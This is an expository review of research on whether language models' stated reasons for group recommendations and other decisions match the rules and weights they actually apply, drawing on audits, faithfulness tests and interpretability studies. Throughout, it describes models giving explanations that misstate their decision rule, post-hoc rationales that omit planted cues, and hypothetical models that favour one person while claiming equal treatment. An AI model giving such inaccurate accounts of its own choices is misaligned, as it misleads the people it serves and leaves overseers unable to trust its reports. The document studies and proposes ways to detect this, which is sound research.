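In their abstract, Waterschoot and colleagues contrast recommendations that often resembled ADD with explanations that typically referred to averaging, which they call "resembling but not identical to ADD aggregation". In this study, adding and averaging give the same ranking because all four members rated every item, as the researchers point out later in the paper. If a model added the ratings but told the group it had averaged them, the difference could not have disadvantaged any member.

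Gemma is a better candidate. About three-quarters of its explanations for 25-item tables mentioned averaging, but its lists matched most pleasure (0.95) better than ADD (0.91). With 50 items, 83.6% of its explanations mentioned averaging, and the scores were 0.84 and 0.82. Gemma's lists also matched least misery less well than any other model's at every table size. That fits a preference for items with one very high rating, because an item's highest and lowest ratings are only weakly correlated (0.25) in random tables like these.

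The difference would matter to a group. Suppose four people rate one item 99, 60, 50 and 40, and all rate another item 70. The first item has the highest single rating, but the second has the higher average, 70 against 62.25. If a model ranked the first item top and told the group that it had the highest average, three of the four members would get an item they liked less, with a false explanation.

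We can't tell from the scores whether this happened often, because the gaps between Gemma's two scores are small (0.04 and 0.02) and the paper gives no margins of error. Gemma could also have tried to average and overestimated the items with a rating in the high nineties, perhaps because large numbers stand out. Its explanation would then be faithful about the method but wrong about the result. The explanation would be unfaithful if Gemma instead ranked items by their highest rating and wrote about averages because explanations usually mention them.

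The researchers compared overall averages, but checking each reply would have helped. They had a list and an explanation from the same reply for every rating table, so they could have counted how many of the replies that mentioned only averaging had the ADD list. The published tables also cover only four labels, which don't include majority rule or least misery, so they don't show how often a model claimed to follow the majority or to protect the least happy member, or what it recommended when it did.

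Even a reply-by-reply check would need an allowance for mistakes, and the first study gives a rough idea of how large. In that study, Waterschoot and colleagues asked Phi-4 for top-ten lists as well as single winners. On tables with four members and 50 items, its lists scored 0.83 on NDCG@10 against the rule it had been given. When they left the rule open in the second study, on tables of the same size, its lists scored 0.84 against ADD. The comparison is loose, since the first figure averages over four rules and the two studies used different rating scales and prompts. But because Phi-4 scored about the same when it was told which rule to use, a score of 0.84 is no evidence that it was doing something other than adding.

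*Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a later system from the same team in which ordinary code, rather than a language model, works out what each of six rules would recommend. A small language model, further trained on people's judgements of group recommendations, then predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable each result would seem, and the group gets the one with the best score. For 16 test groups, the system chose ADD's recommendation six times and least misery's twice. An explanation can correctly name the rule behind a recommendation because the code records it, but explaining why the model gave that rule's result the best score would still require studying the model.

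## An audit of current models where two rules disagree

The small models in the 2025 experiments made so many mistakes on large tables that a wrong recommendation could mean either that the model had misstated its rule or that it had miscalculated. Du made miscalculation much less likely by giving stronger models much smaller tables. The audit, a single-author preprint released in August 2026 before peer review, covers GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and Qwen 3.6 Plus from Alibaba.

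Each table held two people's ratings of five options. Du filled 1,000 tables with random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Du built another 1,000 from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings from half a star to five stars, by pairing users who had rated at least five of the same films. In each set, 600 tables were conflict profiles for ADD and least misery, and the other 400 were controls. Both people had the same favourite in 200 of the controls, and in the other 200 their favourites differed but the two rules still picked the same option.

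Each model responded to every table under three conditions, for a total of 18,000 responses. In the "unspecified" condition, the user asked for a joint recommendation without indicating who should decide how to combine the ratings. In the "kept by users" condition, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off one person's preferences against the other's, and to ask first if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the "delegated" condition, the user let the model choose a reasonable way to combine the preferences and asked for a recommendation with a brief explanation of the approach.

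### The published case

Du published one conflict profile along with the models' answers. The last four rows below follow from the ratings.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest rating | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 4 |

ADD picks C, whose ratings sum to 10. Least misery picks D, whose lowest rating is 4. The choice matters to the person asking, who rated C only 1.

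When the user let the model choose the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked C and Claude Sonnet 5 picked D. Du condenses their rationales to "combined preference" for GPT, aggregating the ratings for Qwen, and maximising the minimum for Claude. Each rationale fits the model's choice. As condensed, Qwen's would also have fitted D, because least misery is another way of aggregating ratings.

The choices leave some doubt about which rule a model used. C has the highest single rating as well as the highest sum, so a model using most pleasure would also have picked it. D has the highest product as well as the highest minimum. The overlap between ADD and most pleasure arises partly because there are only two people. If one option has a higher sum than another but a lower minimum, its other rating must be the highest of the four. So whenever ADD and least misery disagree about two options,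 most pleasure picks the same one as ADD.

A third option can still have the highest rating in the table, such as one that the two people rate 10 and 0. A model that used most pleasure would often pick such an option, which would match neither ADD nor least misery. The models almost never made delegated choices that matched neither rule. On the 600 conflict profiles with random ratings, GPT made 1 such choice, Claude made 15 and Qwen made 5, and on the film ratings there were none. Most pleasure is therefore a poor explanation of the choices that agree with ADD.

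### Applying a named rule

Du gave each model 250 of the conflict profiles with random ratings and told it to find the winner under ADD and under least misery. The models made no errors in these 1,500 trials. Each model's 500 correct answers suggest that its true error rate on this task is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

So if one of these three models picked D on the published table and wrote that D had the highest total, we couldn't blame the error on an inability to add 4 and 4. The model might still have answered without adding anything. The prompts in Du's test named a rule, and a model that can calculate five sums on request won't necessarily do so when a user just asks where to eat.

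This result may not carry over to messier decisions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) looked at poker, where the rule was to follow the strategy game theory recommends. Putting that rule in the prompt did not reliably make any of three models follow it more closely. Of these, Haiku seemed to know the rule but misapply it, while DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied it but worked from unreliable estimates of its chances of winning.

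The second problem could easily arise in a group chat, where a model has to estimate ratings from people's remarks. The model could add its estimates correctly and still be wrong about which restaurant has the highest total.

### Who chooses the rule

When nobody had assigned the choice of rule, the models usually made it themselves. GPT committed to a single option on 93.3% of the conflict profiles, Claude on 97.9% and Qwen on 96.1%. When the user delegated the choice, all three committed every time.

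When the users kept the choice, only one of 3,600 responses to conflict profiles (from GPT) recommended an option. In nearly all of the others, the model set out which option each approach would favour and asked the user which approach to take, which Du calls "structured deferral". The prompt had told the models to ask, so the result shows only that they can follow that instruction. The high commitment rates in the unspecified condition suggest that they usually wouldn't ask without it.

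The models still made some recommendations under the instruction. When both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended an option in 100% of cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. When the favourites differed but ADD and least misery agreed, the rates were lower and much further apart, at 1.0% for GPT, 65.3% for Claude and 20.3% for Qwen. GPT's caution is defensible, since a third rule might have picked a different option.

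A deferral also avoids most of the trouble with rationales, because the model hasn't made a decision and so gives no account of how it reached one. On the published table, a model could write that C has the highest total and that D leaves the less happy person better off. Either user can check both statements against the table in a few seconds.

### Is there a stable rule?

The next table gives the percentage of committed choices on conflict profiles that matched ADD's winner. Nearly all of the rest matched least misery's.

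| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, unspecified | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, unspecified | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

In the unspecified condition, GPT appeared to use ADD when tested on random ratings, but on film ratings it picked ADD's winner only slightly more than half the time. Du warns against treating any of these percentages as a model's settled policy, and a choice that matches ADD could have come from another procedure.

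One such procedure would be a compromise between the two rules. Suppose a model scores each option by

$$s(a) = r_1(a) + r_2(a) - \lambda\,\lvert r_1(a) - r_2(a)\rvert,$$

where $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, is the penalty for each point of difference between the two ratings. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ADD. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is twice the lower rating, which gives least misery. On the published table, C scores $10 - 8\lambda$ and D scores 8, so C wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and D wins if it is above.

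Let $\lambda$ be 0.2, so that C wins by 8.4 to 8. In a second table, option P has ratings of 9 and 2, and option Q has two 5s. P scores 9.6 and Q scores 10, so Q wins although P has the higher sum. The model could tell the first pair of people that it chose the highest total, and the second pair that it protected the less happy person. Each reason would fit the choice it came with, but neither would be the rule the model used for both.

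A fixed compromise of this kind could also explain why GPT matched ADD less often on film ratings. If ADD's winner typically led by a smaller margin on those tables, the same modest penalty for disagreement would more often lead GPT to a different choice. Du doesn't test this, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell whether it's true.

Repeating the same request gives a better idea of how stable the choices are. On 250 conflict profiles where Du didn't say who should choose the rule, the choice changed between identical prompts 8.0% of the time for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. So the same two people, with the same ratings, would get a different answer from Claude about one time in five.

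That is a lot of variation for a supposed rule, but much less than we'd see if the models picked between ADD and least misery at random. Qwen matched ADD about 60% of the time on both kinds of table in the unspecified condition. If it had chosen with those odds regardless of the ratings, two runs would have differed in $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of cases, nearly five times the actual figure. For Claude the same calculation gives roughly 40% to 50%, depending on which kind of table supplies the odds. So each of these two models seems to favour ADD on some tables and least misery on others, depending on the ratings. GPT's 8.0% is less informative, because a model that picks ADD's winner 95.5% of the time would change its choice in about 9% of repeats even if it ignored the particular ratings.

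A model might also switch between several rules, each consistent in itself. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' own preferences, rather than in their choices for groups. Their choices between pairs of options often fit no single ranking, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better. Running one of Du's tables a hundred times could help distinguish switching from a fixed compromise. A model with a fixed compromise should rarely change its answer unless two options have almost equal scores, whereas a model that switches rules should give both answers even when the scores are far apart.

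The description of the options also affected GPT's and Qwen's choices. When Du presented the same ratings as restaurants instead of abstract options, GPT's choice changed in 15.2% of cases, nearly twice as often as when the identical prompt was repeated. Qwen's changed in 17.6%, up from 10.0% on a repeat. Calling the options travel destinations had a similar effect on GPT (14.8%) and a smaller one on Qwen (14.4%). Claude's choices changed in 20.0% of cases with restaurants and 24.0% with travel, close to the 20.4% for a repeat. These descriptions would not affect the choices of a model that followed ADD or least misery.

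Delegating the choice of rule also changed the results. Du compared the two conditions on tables where a model picked one of the two rules' winners both times. With random ratings, delegation lowered GPT's share of ADD choices by 13.8 percentage points and raised Qwen's by 22.3. Ordinary variation between runs can't easily explain shifts this large, since random changes in both directions would mostly cancel out. Claude's share rose by 8.5 points with random ratings and 13.1 with film ratings, while GPT's showed no reliable change with film ratings.

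The delegated prompt included both permission to choose a rule and a request to explain the approach, and Du acknowledges that the comparison can't separate their effects. If the request for an explanation caused some of the shift, researchers who add "explain your choice" to a prompt may be studying a different choice from the one the model would otherwise have made. A fourth condition with a request for an explanation, but no mention of who should choose the rule, would have helped to separate the two effects.

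### Checking the rationale in each reply

Du didn't count how often the models' choices matched the rules they named, but kept the full text of the responses, so someone could still count. The delegated condition is the obvious place to start because the prompt asked for an explanation and the models always made a choice. With 600 conflict profiles in each of two sets and three models, it offers 3,600 replies with a choice and, presumably, a reason. Some replies in the unspecified condition would be useful too. For the published table, GPT chose C and gave the total joint preference as its reason, although the prompt hadn't asked for one.

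The coder, either a person or another model, should read each explanation with the chosen option hidden. Otherwise a coder who knows that C is ADD's winner might read "combined preference" as a reference to the sum. The coder would record which rule the explanation names, or that it names several, names none or is too vague to tell. A program would then work out the named rule's winner from the ratings and compare it with the model's choice.

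Du has already examined the models' choices, which is half of this work. An automated judge recorded whether each response committed to an option. The judge had no information about which model wrote the response or which option each rule favoured. A program then compared the choices with the two rules' winners. In a sample of 270 responses, human coders agreed with the judge 98.5% to 100% of the time on the main questions.

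Coding the reasons would probably be harder. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with decisions under policies, contracts and other written rules. A language model extracted the grounds each response gave, without seeing the reference answer, and a program checked them. People who reviewed 360 of the responses agreed with the resulting labels 84.2% of the time. Averaged over six models, 40.2% of correct decisions had stated grounds that were incomplete or inconsistent with the reference. The tasks supplied the rules, though, so this measures how well models justify a decision under a given rule, whereas a model asked to choose for two friends also has to pick the rule.

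The share of explanations that match choices by chance would also differ between models. If each model's explanations named ADD as often as the model picked ADD's winner, and least misery otherwise, they would match about 76% of Qwen's choices by chance and 52% of Claude's on the film tables in the delegated condition. An agreement rate of 80% would therefore be weak evidence of a connection between explanations and choices for Qwen, and much stronger evidence for Claude.

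Even a perfect match in all 3,600 replies wouldn't show whether a model would use the same rule for the same two people if asked again. Du's repeats don't test this because they didn't use the delegated prompt. A test would need to repeat that prompt on the same tables and record whether the named rule changes whenever the choice does.

Recoding would not test the claim "most of you wanted it". Two people in a conflict profile can't share a favourite, because an option they both rated highest would win under both ADD and least misery. Majority rule therefore has no winner on these tables. Testing the claim requires at least three people and a table like Ana, Ben and Chloe's.

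No study published by late 2026 appears to have made this check reply by reply for group choices, under any rule. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, by Waterschoot and colleagues, came closest, but it compared overall frequencies. In the team's later system, described in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, code handles the rules. The team trained that system on justifications that a larger model wrote for scores people had already given to group recommendations. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an assistant with several users follows explicit policies, but left the general problem of combining their preferences to future work.

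Research on dividing goods gives one reason to expect that the wording of Du's prompt affected the explanations. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own share of a pirates' treasure and examined the written reasoning of three of them. When these models could see everyone's share, they reasoned about their own gain if asked whether to keep or swap their share, and about proportional shares or envy if asked whether it was acceptable. The criteria in their reasoning depended more on the question than on the fairness properties of the division, except when the division left nobody envious. Du's delegated prompt asked for a reasonable way of combining preferences, and GPT's rationale on the published table was "combined preference", which may have described how GPT chose or only repeated the request.

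## Stated criteria compared with measured criteria in other decisions

Researchers have compared models' stated criteria with their choices in several tasks besides group choice. The models judged whether a share of some treasure was acceptable, chose between condos or between drugs, and predicted which patients had heart disease. These tasks all differ from choosing a restaurant for three friends, and some of the results apply to group choice much better than others.

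### Judging a share of treasure

The prompts that Han and colleagues used describe four pirates who have divided ten items. The model plays one of the pirates, who values each item at between $1 and $50 and values a share at the sum of its items. The researchers examined whether the models' judgements followed formal standards of fairness, and two of these standards matter most here. A division is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share more than their own. It is *proportional* if each of the $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of the total value, as they see it. If $v_i(A_h)$ is the value that person $i$ puts on person $h$'s share and $v_i(M)$ is the value they put on all the goods, the two conditions are

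$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_h) \ \text{ for all } i, h \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_i(A_i) \ge \tfrac{1}{n}\, v_i(M) \ \text{ for all } i.$$

In one prompt, the model's share is worth $58 to it and the other three are worth $17, $73 and $93, for a total of $241. The division isn't proportional, because $58 is less than a quarter of the total ($60.25), and it isn't envy-free, because two of the other shares are worth more to the model.

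An envy-free division is always proportional. If a pirate values no other share above their own, their share must be worth at least the average to them, which is a quarter of the total. So the two standards disagree for a pirate only when their share is worth at least a quarter to them but another share is worth more. These cases can show which standard a model applies, as conflict profiles do for aggregation rules.

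Han and colleagues varied the information in the prompt and the question at the end, then examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 wrote before answering. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 4,500 responses and picked the main criterion in each from a fixed list. The table shows the most common criterion for divisions that were not envy-free, with the range of percentages.

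| What the model could see | "Do you find your share acceptable?" | Keep your share or swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own share only | Proportionality (75–100%) | Not tested |
| Everyone's share | Proportionality (28–47%) | Own payoff (65–97%) |
| Everyone's share and how the others valued them | Envy-freeness (56–95%) | Own payoff (65–97%) |

Overall, 37.3% of the responses relied on none of the seven formal notions on the list. Most of these (30.9% of all responses) were based only on the value of the model's own share.

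The labelling may partly explain why the models cited envy-freeness for envy-free divisions whatever the question, because the researchers told the labelling model, GPT-OSS-120B, which notion each division satisfied. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label the responses, and found that it sometimes gave the notion it had been told about instead of the one the response used. The two labelling models agreed on the criterion 77.5% of the time.

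The two labelling models also recorded whether the criterion in each response matched the notion that the division satisfied, and they agreed with each other 87.6% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the criterion matched. Even a match rate wouldn't show whether the tested model's answer followed from its criterion. For example, a model that cites proportionality and then rejects a share worth less than a quarter has applied its criterion correctly, although the division doesn't satisfy it.

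The acceptance rates are more useful for comparing stated and measured criteria. When the models could see only their own share, all three mostly cited proportionality, so they should have accepted shares worth at least a quarter of the total and rejected the rest. Phi-4 almost did, accepting every proportional share and only 3% of the shares that fell short of a quarter but met one of two weaker standards. DeepSeek-70B accepted 82% of the proportional shares, but also 72% to 77% of those that fell short. If it cited proportionality at least 75% of the time for each kind of share, as the reported range suggests, then in at least 47% of its responses to the shares that fell short, it cited proportionality but accepted the share anyway.

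DeepSeek-70B may have treated "about a quarter" as good enough. For example, one prompt has a share worth $47 out of $193, just below the $48.25 that proportionality requires. If the model accepted near misses like this one, its stated criterion left out a tolerance that decided many of its answers, much as "most people liked it" doesn't specify what rating counts as liking. But a tolerance doesn't explain why the model turned down 30% of the shares worth at least half the treasure.

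Phi-4's answers fit its criterion, but this doesn't show that citing proportionality caused them. The criterion also changed with the question, which is fairly reasonable, since someone deciding whether to swap would naturally think about what they could gain. The answers changed too, even with full information. Phi-4 judged 63% of shares acceptable when asked directly but chose to keep only 26% when offered a swap.

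This suggests that asking a model to "find something we can all accept" rather than "find what we'd enjoy most" might change the rule it uses for a group as well as the reasons it gives. Han and colleagues recommend that designers ask a model to report the criterion it applied, but DeepSeek-70B's answers show that such a report can be a poor guide to what the model will accept.

### Dividing goods among other people

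A model choosing a restaurant for Ana, Ben and Chloe has no stake in the answer, unlike a model judging its own share. Studies in which a model divides goods among other people are therefore closer to group choice. Han and colleagues list several, including *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026). In another, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in problems taken from an earlier experiment with people.

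One of their examples has three goods and two people. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The planner may leave a good unassigned. Here are four of the possible divisions.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Their values | Sum | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | 85 | 40 |
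| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 110 | 45 |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | 120 | 40 |

If we treat each division as an option and the values as ratings, ADD picks the last division and least misery picks the third. A planner who cares only about equality picks the first, although both people would be better off with any other division.

When the models had to come up with a division, they rarely gave people equal value unless the division was also envy-free. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions, they consistently picked the equal one. They may have favoured equality in both tasks but struggled to find an equal division among the many possible ones. If so, a model could state its aim accurately and still choose a division that doesn't meet it. Picking a restaurant from a short list is more like picking from a list of divisions, so this problem should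 matter less there.

Hosseini and Khanna also told models to act as someone who cares about a particular kind of fairness, but the models' divisions didn't consistently meet it. All four models also divided the goods differently when cast as one of the recipients, so the pirate results may not apply to a model with no share of its own. These comparisons show how 2024 models' choices changed with the task, but they don't test whether a model's reason fits its choice.

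### Reporting how much each thing counted

Suppose a model counts Ana's ratings three times but reports to the group that it treated everyone equally. To detect this, someone would have to measure how much each member's ratings affected the model's choices and compare the result with its report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for product attributes in *Self-Interpretability*.

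They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. The chooser preferred the option $o$ with the higher score

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

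where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, put on a common scale. Plunkett and colleagues then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser. The training examples never included the weights, so the models had to pick them up from the choices.

The researchers next had each model make 5,000 new choices. They estimated its weights with logistic regression, a statistical method that measures how strongly each factor affects a choice. These measured weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices.

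| Correlation between reported and measured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless for predicting the new weights, so common sense about condos can't explain the trained models' success. Still, with a correlation of 0.54, if the weights and reports both followed a bell curve centred on zero, a report would have the right sign only about 68% of the time. The model would be wrong about whether it liked or disliked high ceilings, for example, in roughly one case out of three. With a correlation of 0.74, the sign would be right about 77% of the time.

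For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have improved just by memorising the answers. The training also helped with 100 new kinds of decision, where the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

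Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found their weights by introspection. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to report those weights. An accurate report would be useful to someone checking a rationale, whether or not it came from introspection.

The same method could measure how much each member of a group counts. If we replace attributes with people, the score of a restaurant $a$ becomes

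$$s(a) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(a),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on member $i$. Equal weights give ADD, and weights of 3, 1 and 1 count Ana three times. Researchers could train a model to favour certain members by known amounts, estimate the weights from its choices and ask it to report them.

Models might report their criteria less accurately for group decisions than they did for condos. There is no standard answer to how much Macbeth cares about a condo's ceilings, but people expect to hear "I counted everyone equally" after a group decision. A model might give that answer by default, and it would be right whenever the model happened to be fair. To tell a default answer from an accurate report, the test would have to include models that favour someone.

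Estimating the members' weights also wouldn't reveal which rule a model used. Least misery scores each restaurant by its lowest rating, and over many random tables each member would supply that rating about equally often. The regression would therefore give roughly equal weights, as it would if the model added the ratings (ADD). It could detect a model that favours Ana, but not one that used least misery and claimed to have added the ratings.

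### Naming what decided a particular choice

A group usually hears a reason for one choice, such as "Chloe's low rating counted against W". A model could get that reason wrong even if it describes its general weights well. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested such reasons in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in versions with and without extended reasoning.

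Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate a weight $\beta_f$ for each attribute $f$. On a new problem, the attribute's contribution was

$$C_f = \beta_f\, d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the difference between the two options in levels, from −2 to 2. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2. Safety is then the main reason to choose A, even though the model generally cares more about efficacy.

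On 100 new problems, the estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute a model named made the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni also asked the models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The top-scoring attribute made the largest contribution 61.3% of the time, so asking in a different way helped very little.

The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% exaggerates the problem in one respect. The researchers looked for the attribute that best supported the *predicted* choice, so when the prediction was wrong, a model that named a reason for its actual choice could not match it. A model that always named an attribute favouring its choice could therefore score at most about 80%. If such a model scored 61.0%, it would have named the right attribute in about 76% of the correctly predicted choices.

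But guessing would also often be right. If all levels were equally likely, only one attribute could support the choice in 24% of the problems, because each option would be better on exactly one. Across all the problems, a model that randomly named an attribute favouring its choice would be right at least 59% of the time when the prediction was correct. By this estimate, the named attributes were right at most 17 percentage points more often than guesses.

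The models also did worse when two attributes mattered almost equally. Freedman and Toni repeated the comparison using the choice each model actually made. The models named the wrong attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Naming the second of two nearly equal reasons isn't very misleading. Some of the easiest cases, though, may have been those where only one attribute favoured the choice.

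Removing an attribute gives more direct evidence. The researchers took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one with the largest measured contribution. Deleting the named attribute changed the choice in 36.0% of cases, while deleting the other changed it in 59.2%. When the researchers instead set an attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 30.6% and 59.6%. In these cases, the models' past choices were a better guide than their stated reasons to what would change their choices.

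Extended reasoning raised the match between named and measured attributes for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen in all three kinds of decision. For Ministral, it lowered the match in all three and also made the model's choices harder to predict.

This test could be adapted to group choice quite easily. Suppose a model picks X for the three friends and says that Chloe's low rating of W made the difference. The tester can change Chloe's rating of every restaurant to 5, so that she no longer favours any of them. Under ADD, W would then beat X by 21 to 19, so a model that had added the ratings should switch to W. If it kept choosing X across many repeats, Chloe's ratings probably hadn't made the difference that the model claimed.

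### Stating a principle in advance

Before giving the model any ratings, the friends could also ask it how it will decide. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared general statements of this kind with later choices. They wrote 23 questions about principles, on morality, risk, fairness and other subjects, and asked the models each one in ten wordings. They then had the models choose between two options in concrete scenarios. Their simplest measure of deviation was the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often its choices followed it. If a model endorsed equality in all ten wordings but chose the equal option in 60% of the scenarios, the deviation would be 0.4.

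The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The averages were lower for the five questions about equality and fairness, at 0.203 and 0.248, although individual questions ranged from 0 to 0.455.

Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played Peter and chose between two women. Someone can believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the woman who earns more. In a fairer comparison, the model said whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, then chose "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer.

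A promise to "be fair to everyone" would be too vague to test in a group chat, so the friends should ask for an exact rule.

Gu and colleagues used separate conversations for the principles and the scenarios because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. This tendency was a problem for their experiment, but it might help the friends. A model that states least misery as its rule before it is given the ratings might be more likely to follow that rule than one that only explains its choice afterwards.

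### Explanations that help people predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model was given the case and the answer, and predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

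The similar patient was a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. They measured the benefit of the explanations as

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}},$$

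which they call normalised simulatability gain. If the explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. Unlike many tests of faithfulness, this one planted no cue that a model could leave out of its explanation, so the results may be better evidence about everyday explanations.

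A convincing explanation might help even if it came from another model, so Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. A model's own explanations helped more in all five families, but never by more than 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. Still, other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, possibly because different models use similar criteria to diagnose heart disease.

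The researchers called an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading it. Among the ten models in one table, this happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A model that makes choices for a group could fail in the same way. For example, it could cite a rule that ignores who gave which ratings, but change its choice when two members swap their ratings.

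A wrong prediction does not always mean that the explanation was false, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain with the model's explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The benefit also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas like the one with the car. Choosing for a group sets some people's interests against others', as the dilemmas do, but the model works from a short list of measurements, as in the medical cases. We can't tell from these results whether the benefit for group choices would be closer to 42.8% or 6.0%.

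Researchers could measure the gain for group choices directly. They could show Ben the original table, the choice of W and the stated reason, that most of the group ranked W first, and then ask him what the model would choose if a rating changed. The result would depend heavily on which ratings they changed. Suppose the model had instead added up the ratings, counting Ana's three times. If Chloe raised her rating of W from 1 to 5, the false reason would still lead Ben to the right prediction, because W wins under both rules. If she instead raised her rating of X from 4 to 6, Ben would predict W but the model would pick X. A test made up mostly of changes like the first could give a false reason a high score.

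## Tests of whether the reason is composed after the choice

A reason can help Ben predict a model's choices even if the model made it up afterward to justify a choice made on other grounds. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the request, altering the written reasoning or changing the numbers inside the model, then checking how the answer and the explanation are affected. None of the studies described here ran such a test on a model choosing for a group, so applying their results to Ana, Ben and Chloe is an inference.

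Later tests follow the approach of two studies from 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) planted cues that pushed models towards particular answers. The models gave convincing explanations for the biased answers without mentioning the cues. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut short the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or added a mistake to it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

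Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted cues in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and found that some models leaned systematically towards yes or no and justified the answer each time. The same method would work on a group choice. A tester could ask whether W suits the three friends better than X and, in a fresh conversation, whether X suits them better than W. A model could say yes to both, citing first choices for W and the higher total for X. Each reason would be true of the table, so the contradiction would show up only when someone compared the two replies.

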